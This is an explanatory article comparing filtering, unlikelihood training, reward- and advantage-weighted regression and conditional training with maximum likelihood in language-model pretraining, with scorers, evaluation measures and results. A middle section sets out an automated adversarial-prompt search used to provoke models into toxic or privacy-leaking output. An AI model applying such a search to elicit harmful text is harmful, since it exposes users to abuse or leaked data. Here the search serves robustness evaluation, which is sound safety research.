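# Filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression compared with maximum likelihood in language-model pretraining

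## Why pretraining copies unwanted text, and the objectives proposed instead

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, and its standard objective is maximum likelihood, which trains the model to predict a large body of text. The model therefore learns to reproduce everything in that text, including insults, private addresses and broken code. Filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) instead use an automatic score for each piece of text to discourage the model from imitating the bad pieces. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared all four with maximum likelihood in one experiment.

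Before pretraining, developers collect and clean the text, often removing harmful or duplicate material. Pretraining on what remains produces a "base model". In post-training, developers adapt this model to a use such as answering questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Starting again to remove a fault is therefore expensive.

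### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This procedure still underlies the leading models, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. For a document $x$ of $T$ tokens, the maximum-likelihood objective (MLE, for maximum likelihood estimation) is

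$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Training looks for the parameters that make the total over all documents as large as possible. Many papers put a minus sign in front, call the result a loss and minimise it, which comes to the same thing.

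The maximum-likelihood formula contains only probabilities, so no term depends on whether a sentence is true, polite or legal to publish. Suppose a training set contains the sentences "The capital of France is Paris" and "My neighbour is an idiot", and that partway through training the model gives the last word of each a probability of 0.1. Each word then contributes log 0.1, or about −2.30, to the total. Raising the probability to 0.2 adds the same amount, about 0.69, for the insult as for the fact.

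More training does not fix this. Suppose that 5% of the continuations of some opening phrase in the training text are insults. A model that assigns insults a probability of 5% has an average log probability of −0.199 on these continuations. A model that assigns them 0.5% scores −0.270, which is worse. The maximum is at the frequency in the training text, so a model that fits the text perfectly, and whose output follows its own probabilities, produces insults after that phrase as often as the text did.

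Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), concluded that the maximum-likelihood objective differs from what people want from a model unless every training document is an example of it. He listed insults and threats, leaked personal details and repeated falsehoods among the results. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pointed out that the most likely continuation of a prompt is often not the one its user would prefer. Given Python code with a bug in it, a model tends to continue with more buggy code, because bugs tend to appear together in the training text. A model that predicts text better can write worse code here, because it picks up the poor quality of the prompt more accurately.

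### What the training text contains

A small but not negligible share of web text is unwanted. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label a million pages from each of three large web collections, Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It classed 2.1% to 4.1% of pages as toxic, counting hate, misinformation, sexual material, and the promotion of crime or self-harm. Another 3.4% to 10.6% discussed such subjects without promoting them. The labels are imperfect, since the model found 79% of the toxic pages in a sample that human experts had also judged. Still, a few per cent of a modern corpus is a lot of text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes of three open collections, the Pile, RedPajama and Nemotron-CC, as 300 billion, 1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens. Over half of the documents in such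 mixes have at least one duplicate. Under maximum likelihood, each copy adds its own terms to the log-likelihood, so an e-mail address that appears on ten copied pages counts ten times.

Personal data offer the most direct evidence of copying. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimated that the Pile holds about 12.6 million e-mail addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses. They checked 483 items of personal data by hand, then gave Pythia models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%. Copying grew with model size for e-mail and IP addresses but not for phone numbers, which all the models seldom got right.

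Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic training text affects a model's output in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose makers had filtered its training text for toxicity, and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit posts that had failed the filter. Only 34 million of the new tokens, under 1% of the 4 billion, came from sentences that a classifier rated as definitely toxic. After ordinary maximum-likelihood training on this mixture, the model produced significantly more toxic text than the original. It also produced more than a version that had received only the harmless Reddit sentences, so the change of subject and style cannot explain the difference.

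Filtering removes unwanted text from the training data, but it can also leave a model less able to recognise such text. The original OLMo model in this experiment was the least toxic but also the worst at recognising toxic comments, because it had seen little abuse in training. The difficulty arises because each token is used in training twice, first as what Yuan and colleagues call a "target" and then as "context". When the model predicts the word "idiot", the word is a target, and training makes it more likely. When the model predicts the reply, "idiot" is part of the context, and training teaches the model what tends to follow an insult. Maximum likelihood always does both, but an objective that treats targets and context separately could, in principle, teach the model what follows an insult without making the insult more likely.

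### Scores, segments and a fixed budget

In a 2023 experiment, Korbak and colleagues asked whether scores attached to the training text can change what a model imitates, and how much ability the model loses as a result. Developers ordinarily wait until post-training to correct bad behaviour. The researchers tried to correct it during pretraining, so that the model would not learn it and then have to unlearn it.

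Each document is a sequence of segments, and each segment is a sequence of tokens that forms a sentence of prose or a line of code. An automatic scorer gives each segment a reward, which is higher for more desirable text. In the experiment, the reward was the negative of one of three quantities: the estimated probability that a sentence is toxic, the rate of personal details in a sentence, or the rate of style errors in a line of Python. The maximum reward is therefore zero, and a clean segment scores zero or just below it. Being true or well written does not raise a harmless sentence's reward.

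For example, a forum post might have three sentences, to which the scorer assigns toxicity probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.9. Each sentence's reward is the negative of its probability, so the post's average reward is about −0.3, and nearly all of that comes from the last sentence.

Every model had the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and every objective had the same training budget of 3.32 billion tokens. The team chose this budget because earlier work on scaling gave it as the best use of computation for a model of that size. They used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, around 1% of it, for prose and 1.5 million Python files for code. Repeated tokens count towards the budget, so if an objective discards documents, the model repeats the remaining ones to reach the total. Each objective therefore gets the same amount of training but not the same variety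 of text. The scale matters for applying the results today, since Nemotron-CC alone is some 2,000 times larger than this budget.

### What each objective does with a bad segment

Filtering leaves out documents whose average reward is below a cut-off and trains by maximum likelihood on the rest. Unlikelihood training uses maximum likelihood on acceptable segments and penalises the probability of each token in unacceptable ones. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is maximum likelihood with each segment weighted by the exponential of its reward. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does the same after subtracting a learned prediction of the reward from the actual reward. The comparison also includes conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" label before each segment and trains by maximum likelihood on the labelled text. It then prompts the model with the "good" label to generate text.

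| Objective | Effect on an unwanted segment | Is the segment still context for later text? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Full weight, like any other segment | Yes |
| Filtering | Drops it with its whole document, if the document's average is below the cut-off | Only if the document stays in |
| Unlikelihood training | Pushes the probability of its tokens down | Yes |
| RWR | Shrinks its weight, though never quite to zero | Yes |
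| AWR | Shrinks its weight if its reward is lower than the prediction | Yes |
| Conditional training | Full weight, but behind a "bad" label | Yes |

In the invented forum post, filtering with a cut-off of, say, −0.1 removes the insult and two harmless sentences. In a document of a thousand harmless sentences, the same insult would hardly change the average score, so the document would pass the filter and the model would be trained on the insult at full weight. The other alternatives act on the insulting sentence and leave the sentences around it in the training text.

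The five objectives differ in the direction of their training signal as well as its strength. RWR and AWR still train the model to produce the insult, but more weakly. Only unlikelihood training pushes the insult's probability below what the model would otherwise give it in that place. Conditional training teaches the model at full strength that such sentences follow the "bad" label, and relies on the "good" label to keep them out of the output later.

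### Capability loss and the Pareto frontier

All of these changes can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Dropping documents also removes the facts and vocabulary in them, small weights leave the model with less to learn from each batch of text, and a penalty on the words of an insult may also affect harmless uses of those words. Capability loss is the drop in general language or coding ability relative to a model trained with maximum likelihood on the same budget. Korbak defines a capability as the ability to do some task of human interest, measured by a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Others call the loss an "alignment tax". It has to be weighed against any improvement in the misalignment score, which is the negative of the average reward for text the trained model generates, so lower is better.

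Measuring both misalignment and capability does not always give a ranking of methods. Suppose method A reduces the misalignment score to 0.002 but lowers a benchmark score by four points, while method B reduces misalignment to 0.005 and lowers the benchmark score by one point. A produces cleaner text but B is more capable, so the choice depends on what the model is for. A developer of a public chatbot might accept the four-point drop, while a developer of a tool for sorting abusive messages might prefer B. Both methods are on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both misalignment and capability. Now suppose better settings reduce B's misalignment score to 0.001 with the same one-point drop. B then beats A on both measures, so A is no longer on the frontier and there is no reason to choose it based on these measures.

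Being on the frontier is only a modest achievement. Maximum likelihood has zero capability loss by definition, so in this example it is also on the frontier, however many insults it produces. The frontier also depends on which methods and settings the experimenters tried and on what they measured. Wang and colleagues also report a Pareto frontier, but theirs plots the toxicity of a model's output against how well the model recognises toxic comments, so a method could do well on it and still have lost general ability.

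## Scoring the training text

Every objective in the comparison except maximum likelihood needs a reward for each segment before training starts. Korbak and colleagues took the rewards from three existing programs, one for each kind of unwanted text.

### The three scorers

Korbak and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the company Unitary that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They chose its "unbiased" version, a form of the 2019 language model RoBERTa with 124 million parameters, as many as the models they were about to train. According to its documentation page, Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the training labels combine the ratings of up to ten people per comment. Raters called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader would be likely to leave the discussion. Because Detoxify learned from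 short comments, the researchers split their documents into sentences and scored each one separately.

For personal data they used Scrubadub, which uses fixed patterns to find e-mail addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, credit-card numbers, US social security numbers, dates of birth, web addresses and login details. It also uses a named-entity recogniser, a small model that finds proper names, to detect people, places and organisations. The reward is minus the number of items found, divided by the number of characters in the sentence. Each item counts the same, so a credit-card number lowers the reward no more than the word "London". Most names in web text belong to cities, companies and public figures, so this reward also penalises a lot of ordinary factual prose.

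For code, they used pycodestyle, a tool that checks programs against PEP8, Python's style guide. Its rules cover spacing, indentation, blank lines and line length, which is limited to 79 characters. According to its documentation, it does not check naming conventions. Apart from a check for syntax errors, its rules have little to do with whether a program works. The reward for a line is minus the number of violations per character, so a line with no violations receives the maximum reward of zero even if the code has a bug.

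### How large the rewards are

The three rewards cover very different ranges below zero. The toxicity figures below come from *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, Unitary's introduction to its Detoxify tool. The other rewards follow from their definitions, assuming the scorer finds every item.

| Text | What the scorer finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" | Toxicity probability of 0.997 | −0.997 |
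| The same sentence without "stupid" | Toxicity probability of 0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| A 100-character sentence with one e-mail address | One item | −0.01 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Two place names in 31 characters | −0.065 |
| An 82-character line of code whose only fault is its length | One violation | −0.012 |
| `x,y=5,6` | Three spacing errors in 7 characters | −0.43 |

A plainly toxic sentence thus has a reward about a hundred times as negative as that of a sentence that reveals an e-mail address. The sentence about Paris also scores worse than the one with the e-mail address, because it is short and contains two names. A personal-data reward near −1 would require an item of personal data at almost every character, which is impossible in real text. Korbak and colleagues later searched for prompts that made their models produce the worst output. The worst toxicity prompts for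 the maximum-likelihood model led to responses with an average toxicity of 0.96. For personal data, the worst prompt they list for any model reached only 0.058, or about one item every 17 characters. Scores for code went as high as 0.71, since a very short line can break several rules at once.

The range of the rewards affects RWR and AWR but not filtering, unlikelihood training or conditional training. Those three compare the reward with a cut-off, so only the order of the scores matters, and multiplying every reward and the cut-off by a hundred would change nothing. RWR puts the reward into an exponential, and AWR does the same with the difference between the reward and a prediction. Unless a constant in the formula rescales the reward, the toxic sentence's reward of −0.997 gives it an RWR weight of about 0.37, so it loses almost two thirds of its influence on training. The sentence with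 the e-mail address has a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.99, so it loses 1%.

A continuous score is more informative than a cut-off if it separates mild faults from serious ones. Detoxify's score does not do this reliably, because it estimates how likely a sentence is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. Unitary reports a score of 91.41% for "Women are not as smart as men" and 99.70% for the complaint about a stupid essay. An objective that uses the exact score would therefore discourage the complaint slightly more than the sexist claim.

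A cut-off avoids that mistake because both sentences count as bad, but someone has to choose the cut-off. The toxicity cut-offs in the 2023 experiment were all between 0.0005 and 0.0008, so a sentence could count as "bad" even if Detoxify rated it almost certainly harmless.

### Sentences, lines and whole documents

Scoring each segment shows where in a document the fault lies. This helped in conditional training, where Korbak and colleagues found that labels on individual segments worked substantially better than labels on whole documents. However, a sentence scored alone loses its context, so a threat quoted in a newspaper looks like any other threat. Scoring single sentences can also miss harm that a discussion conveys as a whole, as in Mendu and colleagues' example of a forum thread about methods of self-harm.

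In code, a line's score can depend on text outside the line. Under PEP8, a top-level function should follow two blank lines. The eight-character line `def f():` therefore scores zero after two blank lines and −0.125 after one. Such cases are common. In the pycodestyle documentation's sample run on the Python 2.5 standard library, 8,644 of the 17,419 violations listed, about half, concern blank lines.

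A model can still learn from these scores because its context includes the preceding lines. It could learn that `def` should not follow a single blank line. But the low reward applies to the whole line, including the function's name and brackets, which are correct. Similarly, in prose, one insulting word lowers the reward for every word in a twenty-word sentence.

Scoring a whole document requires a rule for combining the scores of its parts. The 2023 experiment used the average for filtering. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Alphabet, on long web pages, they cut each page into 500-character pieces and kept the highest score. Taking the maximum catches a single insult that an average would hide, but it also makes false alarms more likely on longer pages. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, a harmless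 page of 100 pieces has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

### Errors on text by and about minorities

Toxicity scorers make some systematic errors. In 2017, users of Perspective API found that it gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87% and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77%. Unitary attributes these scores to the training data, in which comments that mentioned such identities were more often toxic, so the classifier learned to associate the identity words themselves with toxicity.

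Two papers from 2021 found that errors of this kind carry over to language models. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues trained models on text filtered by toxicity score and compared their average loss per token with that of a standard model. Filtering raised the loss on every category of text they tested, and most on text about or by marginalised groups. The standard model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models had higher losses on text about the women than on text about the men. Among ethnic groups, the standard model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, at 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

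In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues studied models detoxified by various methods, such as further training on harmless text. Detoxification made the models disproportionately worse at predicting African-American English and text that mentions minority identities. The models also wrote poorer continuations of prompts in African-American English. The researchers traced the problem to biased labels in the data used to train the toxicity classifiers, so a better training objective alone would not remove it.

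Unitary tried to reduce this bias in the version of Detoxify used in the 2023 experiment by giving extra weight to comments with identity labels during training. It reports a score of 0.936 on a measure designed to detect the bias, against 0.947 for the best entry in the competition that introduced the measure. The measure combines several versions of AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. One version compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not. A score of 0.936 is good, but it measures ranking across the whole scale and is weak evidence about errors at a cut-off as low as 0.0005.

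It also describes online comments, while the Pile contains many other kinds of text. Detoxify's developers warned in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that the model is likely to fail on toxic language unlike its training data. Unitary adds that text containing swear words usually gets a high score, whatever the writer's intent, which could disadvantage vulnerable groups.

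Scrubadub, the personal-data scorer, misses some personal data too. According to its documentation, name detection can never be fully accurate. For example, the tool overlooks a person called River Farrier in a sentence about a river. Some of its patterns, such as those for phone numbers, also depend on a country setting.

A scorer's mistakes do more damage under some objectives than others. If a harmless sentence written in a dialect gets a low reward, reward-weighted regression trains on it a little less, filtering may remove its whole document, and unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid the wording.

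### Small classifiers and language models as scorers

The scorers that take the least compute are lists of forbidden words. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) names such rules and simple classifiers based on short word sequences as the usual toxicity filters. These filters miss a lot of toxic text. Mendu and colleagues classed 3.9% of pages as toxic in FineWeb, a dataset already filtered by keyword, close to the 4.1% in unfiltered Common Crawl.

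Mendu and colleagues labelled these pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a detailed prompt under which a page on suicide prevention need not count as toxic. They checked it against human experts' labels for 491 pages. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages (its recall), and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic (its precision). Perspective API had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 51%. The team had refined the prompt to do well on this evaluation set, so the comparison probably favours GPT-4o. The prompt worked far less well in other models. Recall was only 23% with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, so anyone who changes the model behind such a scorer has to test it again.

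Running GPT-4o on trillions of tokens would be expensive, so the team used its labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that takes up to 1,024 tokens at once. For each of five kinds of harm, it classifies a page as safe, as a discussion of the subject, or as toxic. On pages held back from training, HarmFormer had 88% precision and 81% recall. But GPT-4o had labelled those pages too, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, and any errors the two share count as correct. HarmFormer found 88% of the toxic sexual pages but only 44% of those in the hate and violence category, which is the closest to what Detoxify detects. Many of its false alarms were news reports about hateful or violent incidents, which GPT-4o also tended to mislabel.

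A fairer test used 1,680 short texts from OpenAI with independent labels, 522 of them toxic. The table reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta, tested here with a few examples in its prompt.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
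| GPT-4o with the team's prompt | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

HarmFormer misses far fewer toxic texts than Perspective API but raises more false alarms. Judging by its figures, it flagged about 21% of the harmless texts in the test. That rate would be a serious problem on a web corpus, where most pages are harmless. If 4% of pages were toxic, only about one flagged page in seven would be toxic at the same error rates. The false-alarm rate could be lower on ordinary web pages, which are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the texts in a moderation test. At a rate of 1%, about 78% of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate on a sample of the corpus is therefore more useful for choosing a scorer than an F1 score from a test set in which almost a third of the texts are toxic.

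Korbak and colleagues consider scoring to take little computation compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model and can be compressed further. They give no figure, but training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running one of the same size. In their toxicity experiment the scorer was as large as the model, so scoring the text once would have taken roughly a third as much computation as training on it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same scorer would add about 0.6%. A smaller scorer may do nearly as well, since Unitary reports that a lightweight version of the unbiased Detoxify model scored 0.934 on the bias measure, compared with 0.936 for the full one.

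## Measuring what an objective gains and what it costs

Korbak and colleagues trained a separate model with each of the six objectives for each of three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data, and following PEP8. All the models had the same small architecture and token budget, so differences between them within a task should come from the objectives.

For each objective and task, the researchers used training loss to choose the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) and the batch size (the amount of text per update), so the models can differ in both. Some objectives also have settings of their own, such as the cut-off in filtering or the strength of the penalty in unlikelihood training. The researchers chose these using the misalignment score and the KL from GPT-3, a stand-in for general capability, and then reported the same two measures as their main results.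 This favours objectives with more settings over maximum likelihood, which has none of its own, because every extra attempt is another chance of a lucky score. Luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, but it could determine which of two close objectives scores better.

### Average and worst samples

To calculate the misalignment score, the researchers had each model write 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt, or after the "good" label for conditional training. They scored each text with the program that had scored the training data and took the average. For toxicity, the maximum-likelihood model averaged 0.0141. That could mean every text was slightly suspect, or that one text in 71 was certainly toxic and the rest were clean.

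Measures of the worst samples distinguish these cases. One is the expected maximum, the average highest score in a group of 25 texts. If every text scores 0.0141, it is also 0.0141. If one text in 71 scores 1 and the others score 0, a group of 25 has a 30% chance of containing a toxic text, so the expected maximum is about 0.30. For toxicity and code, the researchers also measured the share of texts above a fixed score.

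The average is also noisy when toxic texts are rare. In the one-in-71 case, it depends on only 58 toxic texts, and another 4,096 texts from the same model would typically give a figure about 0.002 higher or lower. At an average of 0.001, only about four texts would be toxic, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' sampling settings also hide some bad text. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and at each step kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. If a harmless word has a probability of 95% at some point and an insult has 5%, these settings never produce the insult there, while sampling from the model's full distribution would produce it one time in twenty.

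### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

A model that writes clean text without a prompt may still produce insults when someone provokes it. Korbak and colleagues therefore automated the search for provoking prompts, using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The search started from a pool of existing prompts, and each round had three steps:

1. The target model wrote 512 responses to each new prompt. Their average misalignment score became the prompt's score.
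2. The program drew four prompts from the pool at random, favouring those with high scores.
3. InstructGPT received the four prompts as examples and wrote 20 more attempts to cause the same failure, which joined the pool.

In the second step, the chance of drawing a prompt with score $u$ is proportional to $\exp(u/\beta)$. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 0.1, so a prompt that scored 0.5 was about seven times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.3. For the other two tasks, $\beta$ was 0.001, so a difference of only 0.002 had the same effect. The researchers ran ten rounds, repeated the whole search ten times for each model and task, and reported the average score of the prompts in the pool. A model is more robust if this average rises more slowly.

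The researchers adjusted the search, including the number of examples, to get the worst possible responses from the maximum-likelihood model, so the search may work less well on the other models and make them look safer. For code, they scored the prompt together with the response, so a prompt full of style errors raises the score even if the model continues it perfectly. A low score on any task shows only that this search failed, and a more capable adversary might succeed.

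### One scorer for training and testing

The sample scores and the adversarial scores both come from the scorer that guided the training, so they don't measure toxicity that the scorer misses. Suppose 2% of a model's texts are toxic and the scorer detects half of them. If an objective removes nine tenths of the toxic texts that the scorer detects and none of the others, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the true rate falls only from 2% to 1.1%. The model might also learn to avoid the kinds of toxicity that the scorer misses, but checking this would require a different scorer or human readers.

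In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model while a second language model, the judge, compared possible continuations and rewarded the better ones. When they trained for safety, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results.

To improve general quality, they trained one version with each judge and had GPT-OSS-120B grade both. The version trained with the Llama judge won 72.1% of comparisons with the original model, and the version trained with GPT-OSS-120B won 84.3%. GPT-OSS-120B is much larger and may be a better judge, but part of the gap could come from stylistic habits that it rates highly. The GPT-OSS-120B version also led by 51.1 to 49.6 on a set of standard question-answering tests, which need no judge, so some of its advantage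 is probably real.

### KL from GPT-3

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak and colleagues measured how far each model was from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on the assumption that a model closer to GPT-3 is probably more capable. They estimated it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{GPT3}}(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(x_i)}$$

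where $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are texts of up to 64 tokens written by GPT-3, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model under test. They used the same 4,096 texts for every model. For code, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, took the place of GPT-3.

The table gives a worked example of the estimate, using three invented texts and two invented models. Model A was trained with maximum likelihood. Model B is identical except that it has learned to avoid insults.

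| Text written by GPT-3 | Log probability under GPT-3 | Under model A | Gap for A | Under model B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item | −90 | −105 | 15 | −105 | 15 |
| Recipe | −60 | −72 | 12 | −72 | 12 |
| Insulting forum post | −75 | −93 | 18 | −123 | 48 |
| **Average (KL)** | | | **15** | | **25** |

Model B looks much less capable than A, although they differ only in what B's training was meant to change. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that KL from GPT-3 is biased towards models trained as GPT-3 was, by maximum likelihood and without constraints on content. They add that such constraints may change a model's output without making the model worse at any task.

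How much this matters depends on how often GPT-3 writes the unwanted kind of text. If one text in a hundred were an insult, B's KL would be only 0.3 higher than A's. Names of people and places are far more common than insults, so the bias is probably larger for personal data. In earlier trials, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which had been trained on human feedback, and got very similar results. This suggests that the choice of reference model matters little, but InstructGPT also uses names and places freely.

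KL can also understate a serious fault, because it is calculated only on text that GPT-3 wrote. If model A started to produce gibberish half the time and otherwise behaved as before, each of GPT-3's texts would have half its former probability. That would add log 2, or 0.69, to A's KL, raising it only from 15 to 15.69. In practice, Korbak and colleagues found that KL did respond to the worst failures they saw, such as constant repetition.

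### LAMBADA, HumanEval and GLUE

The researchers also tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, and HumanEval, which involves writing programs that pass a set of tests. The models received no further training or worked examples for either. Since LAMBADA checks one word per passage, a good score does not show that a model can write a coherent paragraph.

The HumanEval results are pass@10 and pass@100, the share of problems solved by at least one of 10 or 100 attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A model can therefore have a respectable pass@100 even if nearly all of its individual answers are wrong.

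GLUE is a collection of text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The team fine-tuned each prose model on eight of these tasks by training it further on labelled examples. The models only have to classify text in these tasks, so GLUE can show whether a model learned useful features of language even if it writes poorly.

After fine-tuning, the maximum-likelihood model from the toxicity task averaged 72.1 on GLUE, compared with 53.4 for an untrained network of the same design and 76.0 for OpenAI's GPT-2. Pretraining therefore added about 19 points, so a two-point drop is about a tenth of that gain. The team chose the fine-tuning settings on the maximum-likelihood model and reused them for all the others, which may slightly favour that model. They repeated each fine-tuning run three times, but the error bars do not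 include variation between pretraining runs.

### Clean text that means nothing

A model can avoid unwanted text by writing nothing of value. In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own continuations without a judge, and it ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score of 99.5 was the highest in that set of experiments, against 76.9 for the original model, but it won only 2% of the quality comparisons. Its average on the standard tests fell from 47.6 to 29.5, which understates the damage because a model can earn points on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

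Korbak and colleagues used two main measures to detect repetitive and monotonous text. Entropy, which they calculated over 2,048 samples, is high when a model uses many different tokens about equally often. The share of distinct tokens within each sample is low when a text repeats itself. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score high on both, so neither shows whether a text makes sense. Entropy can also fall for harmless reasons, such as a model no longer naming people.

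Each measure misses some faults that another can reveal:

| Fault | Measures that can miss it | Measures that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | Misalignment score, entropy | LAMBADA, HumanEval, human or model judges of quality |
| Text on very few subjects | Misalignment score, GLUE | KL from GPT-3, entropy |
| Bad text only when provoked | Average and worst unprompted samples | Adversarial prompts |
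| Bad text that the scorer does not recognise | Misalignment score, adversarial prompts | A different scorer or human readers |

### What a comparison would measure today

Few people now use a base model directly, so a comparison today would also test each model after post-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models, some of which had trained on rewritten web text and examples of refusals. Its main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Because a base model continues text instead of answering requests, the researchers first turned the requests into unfinished passages. The standard base model had a rate of 44% and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After safety training, both rates were close to zero, so a test only at that stage would have missed a difference that appeared later. When the researchers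 then fine-tuned both models on harmless mathematics problems, the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the other's rose only slightly.

Post-training can shrink a benefit or even reverse a ranking. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan to the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. More of this text made the base model more toxic but, up to a point, made it less toxic after steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activations as it generates text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out discussion of AI gave small gains in base models, and these diminished after post-training.

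A current test would also check for excessive caution. *Safety Pretraining* counted how often each model refused 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. For harmful requests, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports both how often a model does not refuse and how often its response contains what the request asked for. Gibberish would count as a failure to refuse but not as compliance, so the two rates together help identify a broken model.

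Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer a more interpretable measure of capability than KL. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models by filtering, and measured the loss on medical text, related biology text, and unrelated text. They then calculated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same medical loss. If it needs a hundredth as much as the filtered model, filtering has slowed the learning of medicine a hundredfold. The same calculation on text that a model should handle well would express capability loss as wasted computation.

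Loss masking keeps unwanted tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford warn that evaluating models by loss favors this method, because masking acts directly on the quantity measured. They therefore added multiple-choice questions and free-form answers, and had another language model grade the free-form answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. They also measured how much retraining it took to restore the missing knowledge.

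These tests need larger models than the ones used in 2023. Rathi and Radford ran the question-answering tests only on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, because even the unfiltered smaller models were too weak to show any effect. Tan and colleagues' original 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26.4% on MMLU, a broad four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Such a score could hardly fall, so an unchanged score would not show that an objective had preserved the model's knowledge.

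## What the head-to-head experiment found on each task

Conditional training gave the best combination of clean output and preserved ability in the 2023 experiment. Filtering ranked first or second for clean output on every task, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other objective did. Unlikelihood training worked very well against toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression made the output only slightly cleaner and considerably reduced ability on most measures.

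Korbak and colleagues published most of these results as charts, so the table below gives ranks or descriptions where they state no number. "KL rise" is how much a model's KL divergence from GPT-3 (for prose) or Codex (for code) exceeds that of the maximum-likelihood model (MLE).

| Task and measure | Conditional | Filtering | Unlikelihood | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity** | | | | | |
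| Misalignment score (MLE: 0.0141) | Best, 0.0011 | Second | Large drop | Slight drop | Slight drop |
| Adversarial prompts | In top three | In top three | Best by far | Better than MLE | Better than MLE |
| KL rise | Smallest | Larger | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| LAMBADA accuracy | Just above MLE | Below MLE | Very low | Below MLE | Below MLE |
| **Personal data** | | | | | |
| Misalignment score | Best, 0.0013 | Second | Slight drop | Slight drop | Slight drop |
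| Adversarial prompts | In top two | In top two | Worst | Better than MLE | Better than MLE |
| KL rise | Smaller | Largest | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
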